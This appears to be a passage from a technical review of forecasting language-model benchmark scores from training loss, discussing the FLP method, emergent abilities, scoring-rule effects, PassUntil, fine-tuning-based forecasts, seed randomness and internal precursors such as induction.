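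Xu and colleagues found exceptions. On the CEval benchmark, smaller models could outscore larger ones with the same training loss, perhaps because the smaller models had needed more training to reach it. On GSM8K, models trained with a cosine learning-rate schedule scored worse at every level of loss than models trained at a constant learning rate.

Both effects would make FLP's forecasts too high. The method fits its line to models smaller than the target, and many of its points come from checkpoints saved before the learning rate has reached its minimum. If small or unfinished models score better than a large finished one at the same loss, the line will overestimate the large model's score. FLP's errors were at most 10% in the original trials, so any such bias was probably modest there, but it could grow with a larger gap in size between the fitted models and the target.

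*LLMs on the Line* (2025) studied how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on others, including test questions. The training data largely determined that relation. Model size, optimisation settings and even a switch from the usual transformer architecture to another, Mamba, generally had little effect.

The premise is therefore most likely to hold for models that share the same training data and tokenizer, follow similar learning-rate schedules, and already score above chance. Chen and colleagues met most of these conditions in their main trial. Developers often improve the data between training the sampling models and training the target, which breaks the condition that the data be the same.

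### What changes after pre-training

FLP forecasts the scores of a base model, which has completed only pre-training. Before release, developers usually train it further on example conversations, human preferences or problems with checkable answers. Krajewski and colleagues warn that this further training can change benchmark scores and may require different formulas.

Models with similar pre-training loss can perform differently after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reported such differences in a study of weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. FLP would give these models similar forecasts, which could be right for the base models but wrong for the fine-tuned ones.

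Patel and colleagues provide rougher evidence that general loss is a poor guide to the performance of models with different kinds of later training. They ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The ranking by loss on web text had a correlation of only 0.36 with the ranking by score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A combination of their own measures reached 0.81 on tests that they had kept out of the fitting. The models also differed in their pre-training data, so the weak correlation for loss can't be attributed to later training alone.

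One remedy would be to give the sampling models the same further training as the target and forecast from their new scores. This works only if the training helps small and large models similarly. When Meta added practice questions from GSM8K and MATH to the last phase of pre-training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved by 24.0% on separate GSM8K questions and 6.4% on separate MATH questions, but the 405-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing. A forecast for the larger model based on the smaller one's improvement would have been too high.

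## Are emergent abilities unpredictable? Evidence from thresholds, metrics, fine-tuning and random seeds

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones lack it, and conclude that such abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". Their claim is about smaller models that don't score above chance, whereas FLP and most competing methods forecast from models that already score above it.

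The claim covers only extrapolation from smaller models' scores, and it nearly follows from the definition of an emergent ability. If every small model scores 25 on a four-option test, extending the trend gives 25 for any larger model. This doesn't rule out a forecast from another measurement, such as loss. Wei and colleagues also noted that better training data could lower the scale at which an ability appears. They raised the further difficulty that nobody knows the full range of tasks a language model can perform. FLP can't help with that, because it needs a named benchmark.

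### Jumps created by the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task gives credit only if all five tokens of the answer are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy is p⁵.

| Chance of getting each token right | Accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
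|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps, while accuracy barely moves at first and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest of these models would most likely score zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the abilities other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave all-or-nothing credit for the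 option the model ranks first.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores were no better than chance. But they noted that this did not let them predict the scale at which scores would start to rise. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows it growing smoothly. Either way, a forecaster needs to know whether the finer measure predicts the score that people care about.

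### Why accuracy is harder to predict than likelihood

On multiple-choice tests, much of the predictability disappears between a model's loss and its benchmark score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the calculation of the score step by step for five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's result tracked its training compute.

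For about 90% of questions in ARC Challenge, the harder ARC set, the log-likelihood of the correct answer correlated with compute at above 0.75. Accuracy depends on how that answer compares with the other options, so the next step rescales the probabilities of the listed options to add up to one. After this step, only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

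Accuracy is hard to forecast because the forecast has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the most probable wrong option 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct option twice the probability. Switching to a continuous measure such as the Brier score doesn't solve this. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so it also depends on the wrong options, and it tracked compute no better than the rescaled probabilities did.

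These correlations are for single questions. Averaging over a whole benchmark cancels some of the noise, which helps explain how Krajewski and colleagues could fit benchmark scores so closely with a direct law.

### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

Du and colleagues found benchmarks where the jumps remain under a continuous measure, which suggests that scoring rules don't cause all of them. They tracked models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training runs of 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and tested checkpoints on twelve English and Chinese benchmarks. The scores of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against loss.

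Scores on eight benchmarks rose from the start of training. On MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to chance on the same four benchmarks.

They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option began to rise only at the threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, fell earlier but stayed at or above 0.75 until the threshold. A model scores 0.75 if it gives each of four options a probability of 25%, since (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Confident guessing scores worse, so a model's Brier score can improve just because the model becomes less sure of its guesses.

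This weakens one test in the 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, who showed that jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. Falling confidence could explain some of that smooth improvement. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also saw jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a continuous measure based on probabilities. The scoring rule explains the arithmetic results well, but it can't fully explain the jumps on MMLU.

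Du and colleagues responded by redefining emergence in terms of loss. On their definition, an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This also accounts for jumps with model size. If the number of training tokens is fixed, an ability with a loss threshold η appears once the number of parameters N satisfies

N ≥ N₀ · (η − L_∞)^(−1/α)

where L_∞ is the lowest loss that larger models can approach, and N₀ and α are positive constants from a fit. The required size grows without limit as the threshold gets closer to L_∞.

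They conclude that extrapolating from models with higher loss can't predict every ability of models with lower loss, as Wei and colleagues concluded about smaller and larger models. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their own data and tokenizer. They suggest that the four benchmarks that improved late are simply harder. RACE, whose questions have a similar format to MMLU's, improved from the beginning.

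### What FLP can forecast about an emergent ability

Chen and colleagues built FLP on this work, and their straight line from loss to score applies only below the threshold.

A developer who asks whether an ability is predictable may want to know how it will grow after it has appeared, how much compute it takes to reach a known loss threshold, or when an ability that no available model shows will appear. FLP can forecast growth, and its first formula, solved for compute instead of loss, gives the compute needed to reach a known threshold. It can't forecast when an unseen ability will appear, because there is no data for fitting the line from loss to score until some checkpoint beats chance.

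In the MMLU trial, every model with fewer than 7 billion parameters scored at chance, so Chen and colleagues forecast the 13-billion-parameter model's score from checkpoints of the 7-billion one, with an error of only 3.54%. But the 7-billion model had used 51% as much compute as the 13-billion one, so a developer in their position would have to use about half the target run's compute before making a forecast. FLP also could not have shown that the 7-billion model would beat chance before it did.

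### From a loss threshold to a compute budget

If η is the loss threshold, solving FLP's first formula for compute gives

C = C_N · η^(1/α)

With the worked example's constants, a loss threshold of 2.0 corresponds to about 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs, 2.3 times the compute used to train the 3-billion-parameter model. Because 1/α is about −17, lowering the threshold by 2%, to 1.96, would increase the compute needed by about 40%.

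Including a minimum loss in the fit makes the compute estimate even more sensitive to the loss threshold. Fitting the same two sampling models with a minimum of 1.69 raises the estimated compute for a loss of 2.0 to about 3.1 × 10²² FLOPs, and reaching the 2% lower threshold then takes nearly 80% more compute.

The threshold has to be measured on a model that has crossed it, trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. For example, a checkpoint from the middle of a large run might show where the threshold is, and the formula would then estimate how much compute a smaller model needs to reach it by the end of training.

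### Counting rare successes

One way to forecast an unseen ability is to measure very low success rates. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called PassUntil, in which a model attempts the same problem repeatedly until it succeeds once or twice. The number of successes divided by the number of attempts estimates its success rate. With up to 100,000 attempts per problem, PassUntil can detect success rates near one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

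Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and fitted the success rate with

PU = e^(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. From the smaller models, they forecast the largest model's result on HumanEval with a deviation of 0.05%. The extrapolation was short, though. The series included a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the training data grew in proportion to model size, so the largest model used at most about 2.6 times as much compute as the next one down.

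PassUntil works only on tasks where guessing scores zero. On a four-option test, a rise from 25% to 25.001% would be too small to detect in practice, because it would take nearly 2 billion sampled answers to bring the standard error down to 0.001 percentage points. This excludes MMLU, where FLP's forecasts most needed improvement. Some tasks also improved faster with model size than the formula predicts, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. A forecast based on the formula would be too low for those tasks.

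Chen and colleagues object that PassUntil needs a great deal of compute for sampling and that its results are hard to translate into ordinary benchmark scores. How far the second objection applies depends on the benchmark. PassUntil directly estimates accuracy when a model samples its answers at random. Many benchmarks instead score the model's most probable output, and a success rate of one in 100,000 is little help in predicting when the correct answer will become the most probable one.

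When it works, PassUntil forecasts an unseen ability by showing that the ability already existed at a very low success rate. If a model never succeeds within the sampling limit, the forecaster has no new basis for a forecast.

### Making an ability appear earlier

Snell and colleagues take a different approach that also works on multiple-choice tests. They fine-tune weak models on examples of the task, which makes the ability appear at a higher loss than it otherwise would. With more examples, it appears at an even higher loss.

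They describe each set of scores with a line that is flat down to some loss E and then rises. The turning point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + c

Snell and colleagues estimate the constants k, a and c from the fine-tuned models. To forecast when a model without fine-tuning will show the ability, they extend this curve down to the few examples that a prompt usually contains.

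They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored close to chance without fine-tuning, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then removed the stronger checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed.

| Benchmark | Compute of the first model above chance, relative to the strongest model needed for the forecast |
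|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

These forecasts do predict emergence, including on MMLU, but they don't extrapolate far in compute. Snell and colleagues contrast them with OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in compute, though for an ability that smaller models already had. The margin for counting a forecast as successful is also wide. With the worked example's constants, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes 2.4 times the compute, so a forecast could pass the test and still be off by more than a factor of two in the required compute.

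They also forecast when Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to solve problems from APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the 70-billion-parameter model scored only 0.16%. They predicted a loss threshold 0.15 nats below that model's loss and used a scaling law to convert it into a size of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast because they had no larger Llama 2 model.

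FLP could be combined with this method, which supplies the threshold that FLP lacks. FLP's first formula could then convert that threshold into compute. But fine-tuning requires training examples for the task, and at least some of the fine-tuned models must beat chance. Snell and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### The role of chance

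Studies that repeat the same training run, changing only the random seed, suggest that models don't all gain an ability at the same point. The seed is a number that determines details such as the model's starting parameters. These results conflict with the idea of a loss threshold, which suggests that every model gains the ability at the same point.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the odds of success had changed only a little. The two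 groups also remained distinct under a continuous measure based on loss.

They looked for the same pattern on MMLU with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. Training 80 large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the last layers of a 500-million-parameter model in 80 different ways and trained each version further on news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some versions scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more. All 80 versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better.

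The models' training loss showed no such split. This is a problem for any method based on general loss, because one of two models with nearly the same loss could have the ability while the other lacks it. The MMLU experiment is only indirect evidence about ordinary pre-training, because the models had already been trained and mostly had to relearn how to give an answer. The three large models that Du and colleagues trained all began to score above chance at about the same loss, so the effect of random variation may be smaller there, though three runs are too few to measure it.

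Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied fully pre-trained Pythia models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, some of the smaller models never learned to give the right answer, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds.

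In each case, the probability of the correct answer rose abruptly when the model learned certain attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. Baherwani and colleagues copied these patterns into the checkpoint saved just before the jump. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the model had not improved earlier because it had yet to learn the patterns.

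If these results carry over to large models, a forecast near the threshold should give a probability of success as well as a score. Suppose 40% of runs would score 50 on a four-option test and the rest would stay at 25. The average would be 35, which no run would score. Chen and colleagues trained only one model of each size in their main experiment, so they could not measure how much scores vary between runs of the same size.

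### Warning signs inside the model

When an ability appears at different times in otherwise identical runs, signals from inside the model may be more informative than its loss. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier. Models first develop a component that attends to the previous token, and induction builds on that component.

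Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The earlier component gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to the point when induction appeared. The best rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well by when they developed induction, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

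Howe fixed the rule in advance, and its forecast intervals contained the true onset of induction in all 10 new runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. The fixed delay of 975 steps between the warning and induction did not hold when the learning rate or batch size changed, since halving either one more than doubled the delay. A proportional rule, which puts induction at about 1.19 times the step of the warning, worked better and passed a further test on five runs.

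The warning sign can also give false alarms. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in its own right, and trained ten models that could not acquire induction. The warning sign appeared in all ten. Howe removed the false alarms by requiring the model's behaviour to show an early improvement at the same time.

This kind of forecast can't help a developer choose a compute budget, because it comes during training, whereas FLP's comes before training. It also depends on knowing which internal change precedes the ability. Researchers know this for induction because they have studied many models that already have it. As Howe acknowledges, most of the abilities that worry developers of the largest models have no known precursor.
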